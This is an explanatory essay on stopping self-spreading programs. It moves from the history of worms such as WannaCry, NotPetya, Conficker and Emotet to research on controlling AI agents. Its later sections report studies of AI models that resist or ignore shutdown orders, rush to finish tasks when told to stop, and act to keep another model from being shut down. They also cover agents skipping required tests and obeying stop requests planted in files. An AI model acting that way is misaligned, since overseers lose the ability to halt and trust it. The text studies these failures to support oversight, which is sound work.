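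The maker of Welchia, also called Nachi, did include one safeguard by setting the worm to expire on 1 January 2004. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30% of infected machines. After the new year, the worm appeared to remove itself from the rest as they restarted. On the same list, Lewinski (2004) reported that Welchia had made up about half of all incoming traffic flows on one network and was now "basically dead".

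These are only two operators' observations, but Blaster, which exploited the same flaw a week earlier and had no expiry, is a useful comparison. A year later, researchers watching one unused block of internet addresses still saw Blaster trying to spread from tens of thousands of networks, even though Microsoft had released a removal tool. Many owners either didn't know their machines were infected or didn't care. An expiry needs no action from owners, which is probably why Welchia disappeared while Blaster persisted.

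Welchia caused its worst disruption within days of its release, before it was set to expire. Its maker had chosen the expiry date in advance and couldn't bring it forward when networks began to fail. An overnight agent whose access ends at 6 a.m. poses the same problem if it makes a mistake at 11 p.m.

### A stop nobody had planned

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and displaying demands for payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the NHS had to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. The makers evidently intended to lock people's files, but it isn't clear whether they wanted the worm to spread so far.

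Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry was trying to contact a web domain that nobody owned. He registered it for about $10, as he routinely did to track infections. He learned only afterwards that new copies of WannaCry stopped if they could connect to the domain, so he had accidentally halted much of the outbreak within hours of its start. Outsiders don't know for certain why the makers included the check, but they had left the domain unregistered and apparently had no plan to use it as an off switch.

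The stop didn't unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted, so hospitals still had to restore their computers. It also didn't protect machines that couldn't reach the domain. Security staff often block any address that malicious software tries to contact. Blocking this domain would have disabled the stop, so British officials advised organisations to leave it accessible. Attackers then tried to knock the domain offline by flooding it with traffic, and Hutchins and his colleagues had to keep it running. A variant of WannaCry still halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in August 2018.

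Hutchins had in effect taken over a stop link that the worm's makers had left unguarded. Luckily, he wanted the worm to stop. If a company's agents halted whenever a certain web address responded, anyone who gained control of that address could shut them all down. The company would want to control the address, test the stop in advance, and tell its security staff not to block the address.

As with Slammer, a patch already existed when WannaCry broke out. Microsoft had released it for most supported versions of Windows two months earlier. Hutchins's discovery gave organisations more time to install it, which was possibly as valuable as stopping the worm.

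### Damage far from the target

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, and hit Ukraine first and hardest. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The email provider that hosted the attackers' contact address closed it the same day, and security researchers concluded that the attackers couldn't have unlocked the files anyway. Most therefore believe that the aim was to destroy data and the ransom demand was a disguise.

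In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and described it as part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine. By then it had done extensive damage outside Ukraine, hitting the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck, FedEx's European delivery business and Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The White House assessed the total damage at more than $10 billion, a former official confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for *Wired*. The government didn't publish its calculation, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

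It is hard to tell how much of this the attackers intended. The damage to Rosneft suggests they didn't fully control where the worm spread, since a Russian military unit had no obvious reason to attack a Russian oil company. But they may have expected and accepted harm to foreign companies, or even wanted to discourage those companies from doing business in Ukraine.

Nobody found a kill switch for NotPetya like WannaCry's domain. Researchers worked out how to protect individual machines in advance, but this was little use to organisations the worm had already reached. Greenberg reported that NotPetya took down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. A stop order from the attackers could have protected computers the worm hadn't yet reached, but couldn't have restored any data.

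Recovery depended on copies that the worm hadn't touched. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It had backups of most servers but had lost nearly every copy of the records that control who can log in to its network. According to Greenberg, the only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected a computer before NotPetya struck. Maersk had assumed that these copies could replace one another, which works if one of them fails but not if the same program wipes them all at once. Similarly, the call that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups.

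### How little five famous worms can prove

These worms are famous because they did so much harm. A worm that stopped spreading after infecting forty machines, or one whose maker quietly stopped it, wouldn't have made the news. The five cases therefore can't show how often a self-copying program does serious damage when nobody can recall it.

The makers' aims are also partly guesswork. Nobody has identified who wrote Slammer, and the main evidence of intent is the program itself. Nicholas Weaver, who helped measure the worm, said its authors could have made it erase hard drives, according to SDSC, a supercomputer centre in San Diego. The researchers took this as a sign that the worm's authors didn't mean to harm the infected machines, but somebody who wanted to jam networks had no need to erase anything.

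Spafford objected to similar reasoning about Morris. Some computer professionals were calling Morris a prankster or a careless experimenter before he had explained himself. The court later accepted that he wanted to expose security flaws, so the charitable guess about him was at least partly right.

The effect of the missing channel is also hard to separate from the effects of other problems. Slammer and NotPetya spread too fast for people to intervene. Morris's safeguard against duplicates didn't work properly, and Welchia's maker evidently hadn't tested how much traffic it would generate on a large network. Unpatched machines made several of the outbreaks worse. A recall link would not have fixed any of these problems, but it might have limited the damage from some of them.

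A link also helps only if the person who controls it wants to stop the harm. Morris did, and Welchia's maker might have. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya were probably attacking on purpose, and could have used a working link to do more damage. Morris's worm is therefore the main historical evidence for being able to recall a program. His position was also the closest to that of an engineer whose agent has misread an instruction. He had made a mistake, noticed it the same night and knew how to fix it, but he had no quick way to reach the machines or the people who ran them.

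## Worms and malware with a working control channel

Years before Morris released his worm, two researchers at Xerox, Shoch and Hupp, lost control of a self-copying program overnight. They stopped every copy the next morning with one message. *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (1982) describes how they had prepared for this and what the message couldn't fix.

### An emergency stop at Xerox

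Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 computers on one network, and many were idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wrote programs that ran in pieces on several idle machines at once. The pieces communicated with each other, and if one stopped responding, the others found a free machine and started a replacement there. These programs ran only on machines that accepted them, and they could not write to a disk left in the drive.

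One night the researchers left a small worm running to test this mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of machines apparently crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could load onto a new computer but not run there. The worm therefore stayed short of working copies and kept trying to add more. Nobody could tell which machines still held active copies, and some of the machines were behind locked doors.

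Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a message across the network telling every copy to stop, and every copy did. But about 100 crashed machines remained around the building. They couldn't receive anything over the network, so somebody had to walk up to each one and restart it.

The stop didn't depend on the worm's own method of managing its size, which had failed. A stop that relied on that method might have failed too. This is a good reason to give an AI agent a stop that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message and deciding how to respond.

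Shoch and Hupp also found that a broken link could make a worm grow. If a worm had two pieces at opposite ends of the network and somebody disconnected the equipment between them, each piece would treat the other as lost and start a replacement. When the connection returned, there would be two worms. A supervising AI agent could make the same mistake by replacing a helper it can't reach, leaving two helpers to move the same customer records. A company could prevent this by having each helper stop after ten minutes without contact and having the supervisor wait fifteen minutes before starting another.

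The researchers later made each piece of a worm shut itself down if it kept having trouble receiving messages from the others. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past a limit. The emergency stop had worked only after people arrived in the morning, but the watcher could act at night. Its log also helped them work out what had gone wrong. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them. One ran for more than a month.

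These were good conditions for a stop order. The researchers knew the machines and the network, and no outsider was trying to take over the link.

### Blocking Conficker's orders

Criminals who infect computers usually want a control channel so that they can keep using the machines. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, gave its unknown author potential control of millions of Windows computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the volunteers who tried to stop the author from sending those computers new orders. The volunteers included staff from Microsoft, antivirus companies, universities and the organisations that run the internet's address system.

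The volunteers largely succeeded, but they had almost no room for error. In March 2009 they missed a few of the addresses they needed to block, and the author moved nearly a million computers to a new version. The volunteers then had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries. The press predicted trouble for 1 April, when the new version was due to begin seeking instructions, but nothing happened. A week later the author installed other malicious software on some machines. When the study was written in mid-2010, nobody had seen any further orders.

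Defenders in this position need to succeed nearly every time. If they must block a thousand routes a day and succeed 99.9% of the time, they still leave one open each day on average. The group's members had jobs elsewhere, and several described burnout. When The Rendon Group asked what advice they would give their earlier selves, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. The work also affected bystanders such as Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect one of its web addresses because traffic from infected computers might have overwhelmed its site.

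Blocking the author's orders didn't stop Conficker, because its copies could spread without them. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some for a second time. The volunteers who blocked the orders couldn't send a removal order of their own. At least five million computers remained infected in 2010, and members who had hoped to clean them up called that effort an "absolute failure". An undated count in Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, shows infected machines every day in more than 12,000 separately run networks.

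A company that discovers an intruder giving orders to its AI agent could face the same problem. Blocking the intruder prevents new orders, but the agent may keep carrying out the last one. The company also needs to stop the agent, for example by revoking its credentials.

### Police take over Emotet

Police achieved more against Emotet because they took over its channel instead of only blocking it. Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that targeted bank customers. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, and some of those buyers installed ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

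In January 2021, police from several countries took control of the servers that ran Emotet. BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* explains that they disabled its malicious functions and left the infected machines able to contact only police-controlled servers. On 25 April, a command they had sent over the same link removed the malware. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of infected computers at roughly one million. Germany's federal criminal police led the removal, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

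The police had the same power over these machines as the criminals had before them. They used a control channel to clean close to a million computers, about as many as Conficker's author had upgraded through one.

DIGIT reported that the clean-up did not remove other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet. An owner might reasonably have assumed the police had fixed the computer while a second program was still stealing passwords. The operation didn't end Emotet either, and researchers began seeing new infections in November 2021.

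The removal was also legally doubtful. The police changed software on victims' computers, and most of the victims had probably never heard of the operation. Authority to seize a criminal's server doesn't obviously include authority to alter a victim's computer, especially in another country. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine expected privacy advocates to question such operations as intrusive and unwarranted.

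The same expert warned that removal might damage computers with unusual configurations. A command that broke only one machine in 10,000 would break 100 out of a million, and the police would have no easy way of knowing whether any of them ran hospital equipment. Deleting a program can also destroy evidence the owner needs to work out what else got in.

Supporters of removal could point to Conficker and Blaster, which stayed on many computers for years because owners did nothing. Infected computers can be used to harm other people, so leaving the choice to owners carries risks too. But the police had already disabled Emotet's malicious functions in January, so the danger was less urgent by April. The better argument for removal was that police would otherwise have had to guard the servers indefinitely, because anyone who took them would have gained control of a million computers.

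A court order can settle part of the legal question. In the same month, an American court allowed the FBI to delete back doors, or hidden ways in, that hackers had left on hundreds of email servers, all of them in the United States. The owners hadn't agreed to this either. The FBI didn't repair the flaw the hackers had used, so the owners still had to.

The expert also worried about setting a precedent. Hostile states might run their own clean-up operations, or disguise attacks as clean-ups, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Like the police, the maker of Welchia had altered other people's computers without asking, apparently to help them. But the police could at least choose the date, test their command first, and be held to account afterwards.

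### Stuxnet's spread beyond its target

Stuxnet had a control channel and an expiry date, but it still spread to computers its makers had no apparent reason to infect. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have widely attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged making it.

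Stuxnet's makers released several versions, so they were still managing the operation after it began. Copies on ordinary networks could contact them, but the centrifuge plant's network had no internet connection, so the makers couldn't rely on reaching the copies that did the damage. Those copies had to work largely without supervision.

Stuxnet also turned up in Indonesia, India and the United States. After its discovery, defenders redirected its contact traffic, which cut the makers off from the escaped copies two years before the worm's expiry date of 24 June 2012. *The New York Times* reported that people discovered the worm because it had spread too far, although other accounts dispute this.

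The escaped copies did no known physical damage. The makers had restricted the destructive part to equipment arranged as it was at Natanz, so it stayed inactive on other computers. This limit kept the damage to one site even though neither the channel nor the expiry date had stopped the worm from spreading beyond it. Owners elsewhere still had to find and remove the copies.

A limit that precise required detailed knowledge of one plant. An engineer who writes "clean up old branches" has given the agent nothing comparable.

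A recall also can't erase what other people have learned from a program. Stuxnet had an expiry date, but researchers studied it closely after its release, and a later piece of malware apparently imitated some of its methods.

### How the cases compare

The table sets these four programs beside the five whose makers had no known way to recall them.

| Program | Channel | Interruption | Recovery | Reach |
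|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | None | The maker's warning came too late | Administrators cleaned their own machines | Probably fewer than 3,000 computers |
| Slammer, 2003 | None known | Networks blocked it after it had peaked | Owners restarted and patched machines | At least 74,856 addresses |
| Welchia, 2003 | None known | Expired after about four months | Largely removed itself after expiry | Many organisations, including the US Navy |
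| WannaCry, 2017 | None known for recall | An outsider halted much of it by accident | Owners restored files where they could | More than 200,000 computers |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None known for recall | No general stop | Victims rebuilt from surviving copies | Companies in many countries |
| Xerox worm | Held by its authors | One message stopped every copy | Staff restarted machines by hand | About 100 computers at one site |
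| Conficker, 2008 | Defenders mostly blocked it | Orders largely stopped, but spread continued | At least five million machines still infected in 2010 | Millions of computers |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Unreliable at the target, later cut | Expired in 2012 | Owners removed copies | Several countries, with physical damage at one plant |
| Emotet, 2014 | Police took it over in 2021 | Police disabled it | Police removed it, but not other malware | About a million computers at removal |

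Two of the four programs with channels allowed a quick and nearly complete stop, and none of the five without channels did. Having a channel doesn't seem to have limited how far programs spread, though. Conficker, whose author used its channel to update it, infected far more computers than Slammer, which had no channel. A criminal with a channel can fix bugs and find new uses for infected machines, which is a reason to infect more of them.

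The two groups also differ in other ways, so we can learn little about a channel's effect by counting the successes in each. Slammer spread in minutes, while Emotet's operators built their network over years, so police had time to plan. Emotet was also not purely a worm, since it often needed somebody to open an email. The Xerox researchers worked with their colleagues' machines.

The events within each case are better evidence. The Xerox copies stopped when the message went out. Police sent a command that removed Emotet from computers whose owners had done nothing. In both cases the people who controlled the channel wanted to stop the program and could reach the running copies. The people fighting Conficker could not send it commands, and Stuxnet's makers had no dependable link to the plant.

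### Whether states should use only tools they can recall

Governments also put software on other people's computers to spy or cause damage. The laws of war forbid weapons that nobody can aim. A cyber weapon can comply if an attacker can direct it at chosen targets and keep it from doing much harm elsewhere.

Confining an attack's damage doesn't always require a channel. Stuxnet's makers confined its physical damage through limits they set beforehand. People directed much of North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony step by step, and the attack did little damage outside the company. Both methods required knowing a lot about the target.

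Some specialists want states to be able to recall their tools as well. In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) argue that a worm should have clear boundaries and that its operator should be able to stop it at any time. They also want states to test tools before use, keep criminals from using them and log what operators do. They think rival powers might agree to such rules because none would have to give up spying.

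Adams and colleagues compare two spying campaigns. Russian hackers got into thousands of organisations through software made by SolarWinds, an American company, then disabled almost all of their back doors without using them. In the other campaign, hackers whom the US government linked to China put back doors on hundreds of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers. They left these open with easily guessed passwords, so criminals could use them too. The FBI removed some of them with a court's approval.

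A back door is a channel, and the Exchange hackers left theirs open to anyone who found it. An operator who can no longer supervise a tool should therefore close the channel, ideally after using it to remove the tool. Likewise, a company that stops using an AI agent should close the agent's account.

Being able to stop a tool helps only if the operator learns that something has gone wrong. A state might disable a foreign ministry's mail server without knowing that the health ministry uses it too. The operator may then watch only the foreign ministry and see nothing unexpected while hospitals lose their email.

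A state can also reduce later harm by disclosing the flaw its tool used, so that owners can patch their computers. The state then gives up the chance to use the flaw again, and disclosure protects only those who install the patch. Two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have kept Conficker out, one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it.

The main objection to a recall link is that it exposes the operator. Investigators may trace its traffic, so governments that want to deny involvement have an obvious reason to prefer tools that never report back. The target may also block the link or use it to disarm the weapon, and a rival might take it over and use the tool for something else. Conficker and Emotet show that outsiders can block or seize a channel.

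But the objection applies only to limits that need a link. An expiry date and a restriction to particular targets send no traffic. The makers have to choose these limits in advance, though, whereas a recall can deal with a mistake nobody expected. For a program as fast as NotPetya, strict boundaries would matter much more than a recall, which is more useful for a program that stays in place for months. If a government can't accept the exposure that comes with a link and can't set reliable boundaries, it shouldn't release a program that spreads by itself.

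Checking whether states were following such a rule would also be hard. Adams and colleagues say technical analysis can often document reckless behaviour, such as leaving a back door open. Outsiders may find it harder to tell whether an operator could have stopped a tool but chose not to.

In an article for War on the Rocks, a scholar who studied responses to major incidents with the computer scientist Tyler Moore suggests that fears about the unintended effects of cyberattacks may be exaggerated, and that the effects may be temporary. Even if this is true of most operations, the case for limits is strong, because a single failure can be as costly as NotPetya.

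### Autonomous agents in cyber operations

Reports from 2025 and 2026 extend this argument to AI agents that carry out cyber operations with little or no human direction. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026) considers the possibility that operators lose control of such agents for a long time. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article based on that report, describes three ways this could happen. A design flaw might make an agent drift from its task, an adversary might subvert it, or several agents might interact in unexpected ways.

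The older cases are rough precedents. The Xerox worm went wrong through a fault, and police took over Emotet from its operators. But the Xerox copies could not evaluate the stop message, whereas an AI agent might misread a stop order or treat it as an obstacle to its task. Just Security points out that agents built to overcome an adversary's defences would be the most likely to have the skills to resist a shutdown.

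Shutting an agent down from outside is also harder in this setting. A company can switch off its own server if an agent ignores an order, but a state can't switch off an adversary's computers, so it depends more on the agent's obedience. If the state kept the AI model on servers it controls, it could stop the agent without its cooperation, but this wouldn't undo changes the agent had already made elsewhere.

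Just Security recommends fail-safe mechanisms and monitoring for signs that somebody has tampered with an agent, but it warns against relying on technical measures alone. It also recommends that senior officials authorise high-risk operations after a written risk assessment, and that states promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems. It says a complete ban would probably fail because states have strong reasons to want the technology.

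Another approach is to limit the harm a failure does. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes political measures, AI defences and "analogue resilience", which broadly means keeping essential services able to run without their usual computer systems. A hospital that can work on paper for a few days is better protected against both an agent nobody can recall and an ordinary power cut, so the preparation is worthwhile even if the forecasts about AI are wrong.

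The question became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered a programme under which American companies could carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with federal oversight. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. The article recommends eight safeguards, including trials on simulated networks, live monitoring, tamper-proof logs and a built-in way for trained operators to restrict or shut down an agent. It also recommends narrowing the set of permitted targets to account for the risk of losing control. It cites the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents as a warning that control can already fail.

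Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that an agent can pass a security assessment and then behave less safely once it has new tools or meets hostile content. So they want people to monitor agents in operation and be able to suspend or restrict any whose behaviour changes. They also think high-risk uses should need political approval, rather than being left to operators or the company that made the model.

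More monitoring slows agents down, and speed is much of the reason for using them. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), from the US Army's Cyber Institute, treats how often people should check an agent's actions as an open research problem. One option it raises is for agents to flag decisions they are unsure about, though an agent that is confidently wrong would not flag its mistake.

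Dotterrer and colleagues also describe why good rules are hard to write. Operators don't trust the agents enough to use them, so nobody gains the experience that the rules should draw on. Meanwhile, rivals' use of the technology increases the pressure to deploy it before those rules exist. Trials on an isolated network could provide some of that experience. Similarly, Shoch and Hupp learned how their worms failed by running them on machines in their own building, with an emergency stop ready.

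## Experiments on stopping AI agents and supervising many at once

Unlike the Xerox worm, an AI agent can read a stop message and keep working. Even an agent that obeys needs someone to notice that it should stop, and that person may be watching several other agents. Researchers have tested both whether agents stop when told to and how well people supervise many agents at once.

### How often current models stop

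*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models with 63,000 stop requests. The researchers took records of coding agents at work, cut each record off partway through, inserted a request to stop and noted what the model did next. Some requests were plain instructions to stop, while others were notices that the task had been cancelled or the computing budget had nearly run out. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that its operator had sent the request.

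Models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software-repair tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions of real developers' work. Refusing, postponing and continuing counted as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time in each setting. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model anyone can download, failed 11.7% of the time on command-line tasks. In the developers' sessions, it failed to comply with 18.2% of plain instructions to stop.

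Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful signature check. In about a quarter, the model explained that the task took priority. Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning by saying it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An engineer who gives a reason for stopping may therefore cause the agent to hurry instead. In most failures on the other two sets of tasks, the model simply issued its next command without refusing the request.

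Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as unsigned text. They also planted stop requests in files that agents read during their work, where the right response is to keep going. These are the results for command-line tasks:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
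| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 benefited most clearly from the signature. It disobeyed almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but obeyed every request it could verify, and it obeyed only one planted request. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every unsigned request, including most of the planted ones. Without signatures, an overseer mostly has to choose between an agent that is hard to stop and one that strangers can also stop.

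Low failure rates matter more when one person runs many agents. If an engineer tells 50 agents to stop and each has a 1.4% chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one carries on is about 51%. This assumes the agents fail independently. Copies of one model in similar situations might fail together, in which case failures would happen less often but involve more agents at once.

The engineer can repeat the order, but a stop that doesn't need the model's cooperation is safer. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave six mostly older models a task and sent a halt notice in the middle. The agents stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials (23%). When the software running the agent watched for the notice and ended the session itself, all 120 stopped. Working software should always do this, so the result doesn't measure the models' behavior. The software also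 never halted a session by mistake in 60 trials without a notice.

In a separate test, Munirathinam put the stop notice directly into the conversation for two older OpenAI models. The models acknowledged it in all 20 trials and finished the job anyway. An overseer should check that an agent's activity has ended, even if the agent has acknowledged the stop notice.

### The dispute over the 2025 shutdown tests

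The best-known experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies risks from AI. In 2025 its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the study covered thirteen models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95% of the time.

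Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. By contrast, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade varied both the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt, which may explain the difference.

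Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. In a similar test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. An advance instruction to accept shutdown raised this to 84%. The rate reached 100% when the researchers said that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply. It stayed at 100% even when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one.

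Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted a model as failing even if it only looked around before complying. They also found that the model's written reasoning often expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. They concluded that the experiment offered little evidence of a drive to survive.

One of Palisade's researchers replied that the team had never claimed such a drive and also attributed the behaviour largely to the models' push to finish tasks. But some models had still resisted when given Palisade's own version of the clearer instruction. The researcher added that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one offers limited reassurance.

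The two sides therefore agree on much of the cause and differ more on how reassuring it is. If an agent resists only because it treats the task as the higher priority, its overseer can specify that stopping comes first. This takes little effort and probably works in situations the overseer has foreseen. But an agent can be hard to stop even without a goal of surviving, because almost any unfinished job gives it a reason to continue. The shutdown problem is the theoretical version of this difficulty.

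The newer results fit the task-completion explanation fairly well. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested had instructions on how to stop and whom to obey, and most almost always complied. The others often mentioned unfinished work when they did not comply, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's low failure rate doesn't prove that OpenAI has fixed what Palisade saw in GPT-5, because the two tests used different tasks and counted different things.

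Agents may also fail to stop each other. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would shut down another model if completed. All seven acted to keep the other model running. A company that uses one agent to supervise its helpers should therefore have another way to stop the helpers.

### Whether agents ask for help at the right moments

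An overseer can answer an agent's questions only if the agent asks them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts hidden or muddled. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, which supplied a fact only when asked about it.

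Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing ones. That 39.3% was still the highest score among the four models when they had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. Companies have since released stronger models, which may well ask better questions.

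The models also went wrong in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14.0% of the gaps and mostly guessed at the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59.2% of the gaps, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant. An engineer supervising GPT-5.3-Codex would rarely be interrupted but would later find wrong answers, while one supervising Gemini would get many irrelevant questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a small model to ask better questions, which also improved its work.

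Asking for a plan before the agent starts, as General Grant did with Sherman, would catch only some of these gaps. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the missing facts became noticeable only after work had begun, when the overseer may no longer be available. The harm from a late answer is less clear because, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes, benchmarks of long tasks generally don't vary when the answer arrives.

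Agents also have to recognise when they can't finish without help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software-repair tasks and introduced faults that only somebody outside could fix, such as making the source files read-only. In 98.6% of these runs the agent found enough evidence of the problem, typically within about eight steps. It then made an average of 39 more attempts to run commands or edit files, and 34.0% of the runs continued until the 80-step limit.

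Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. It also made agents less likely to attempt something unsafe, such as skipping the tests they were supposed to pass, after they had enough evidence to stop. This happened in 0.68% of runs, down from 3.89%. Agents could already end a run by reporting that they had not verified their work, so the change suggests many needed a more explicit invitation to stop.

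The tool had drawbacks. In ten runs, an agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that pointed out the accumulated evidence, and this model's rate of asking for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%.

GPT-5.6 Terra judged 74.1% of the agents' requests for help good enough to act on without further questions. Most of the others explained what was broken but not what the agent had already done or checked, so an engineer would have to read the log before fixing anything. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the eight models it judged, and it gave its own requests the highest score. It wasn't told which model had written each request, but it may have scored its own style higher.

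### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers had to work out how many machines one person can handle long before AI agents existed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the title's term for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. The estimate depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works well unattended, and interaction time (IT), which is how long each contact with the operator takes. Fan-out is about

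NT/IT + 1.

Suppose each robot works well for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While the first robot works, the operator has time to attend to nine others, so one person can handle ten. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) considers the design of the interface as well as the robot's autonomy, both of which affect this estimate. An interface that halved the attention each robot needs to 90 seconds would raise the estimate to 19.

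An operator with ten robots has no spare time, and the schedule works only if each robot needs attention just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If the time a robot runs unattended and the length of each contact instead vary randomly, following the exponential distribution common in queueing models, each of the ten robots waits an average of about six minutes for its three-minute contact, even though the operator is idle about 17% of the time. With five robots, the average wait falls to about a minute and a half. Later versions of the fan-out formula include waiting time and the time an operator loses working out what a robot has been doing.

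Running operators at full capacity may be a mistake. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators sharing several robots, using an experiment with people and a computer simulation. The experiment suggested that operators who coordinated might have spare capacity, and the simulation suggested that they might do better by keeping some of it in reserve. Waymo's remote staff had too little spare capacity when San Francisco's traffic signals went out and requests from the company's cars suddenly rose.

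The formula also assumes that the robots work independently. Agents that share a codebase often don't, because an answer to one can change what another should do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that must wait for the same person to answer their questions. For example, an agent that buys supplies might find a missing specification in old orders or ask the purchasing manager. Asking makes less sense if another agent is waiting with a question that only the manager can answer. Calculating the best policy becomes exponentially harder as the number of tasks grows, so a company with dozens of agents would probably need a simpler rule.

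Neglect time is also easy to overestimate for an AI agent. A robot that drives into a wall visibly stops making progress, but an agent that has guessed at a missing fact can look productive for hours. Claude Code's longer runs between interruptions therefore don't by themselves show that one person can supervise more copies. If an agent goes four hours without asking a question but usually makes a serious mistake within 30 minutes, its neglect time is at most 30 minutes. Measuring it properly requires checking the work at different intervals to find when quality begins to fall.

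### What people approve

Fan-out measures how many agents an overseer has time to attend to, but not how good the decisions will be. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

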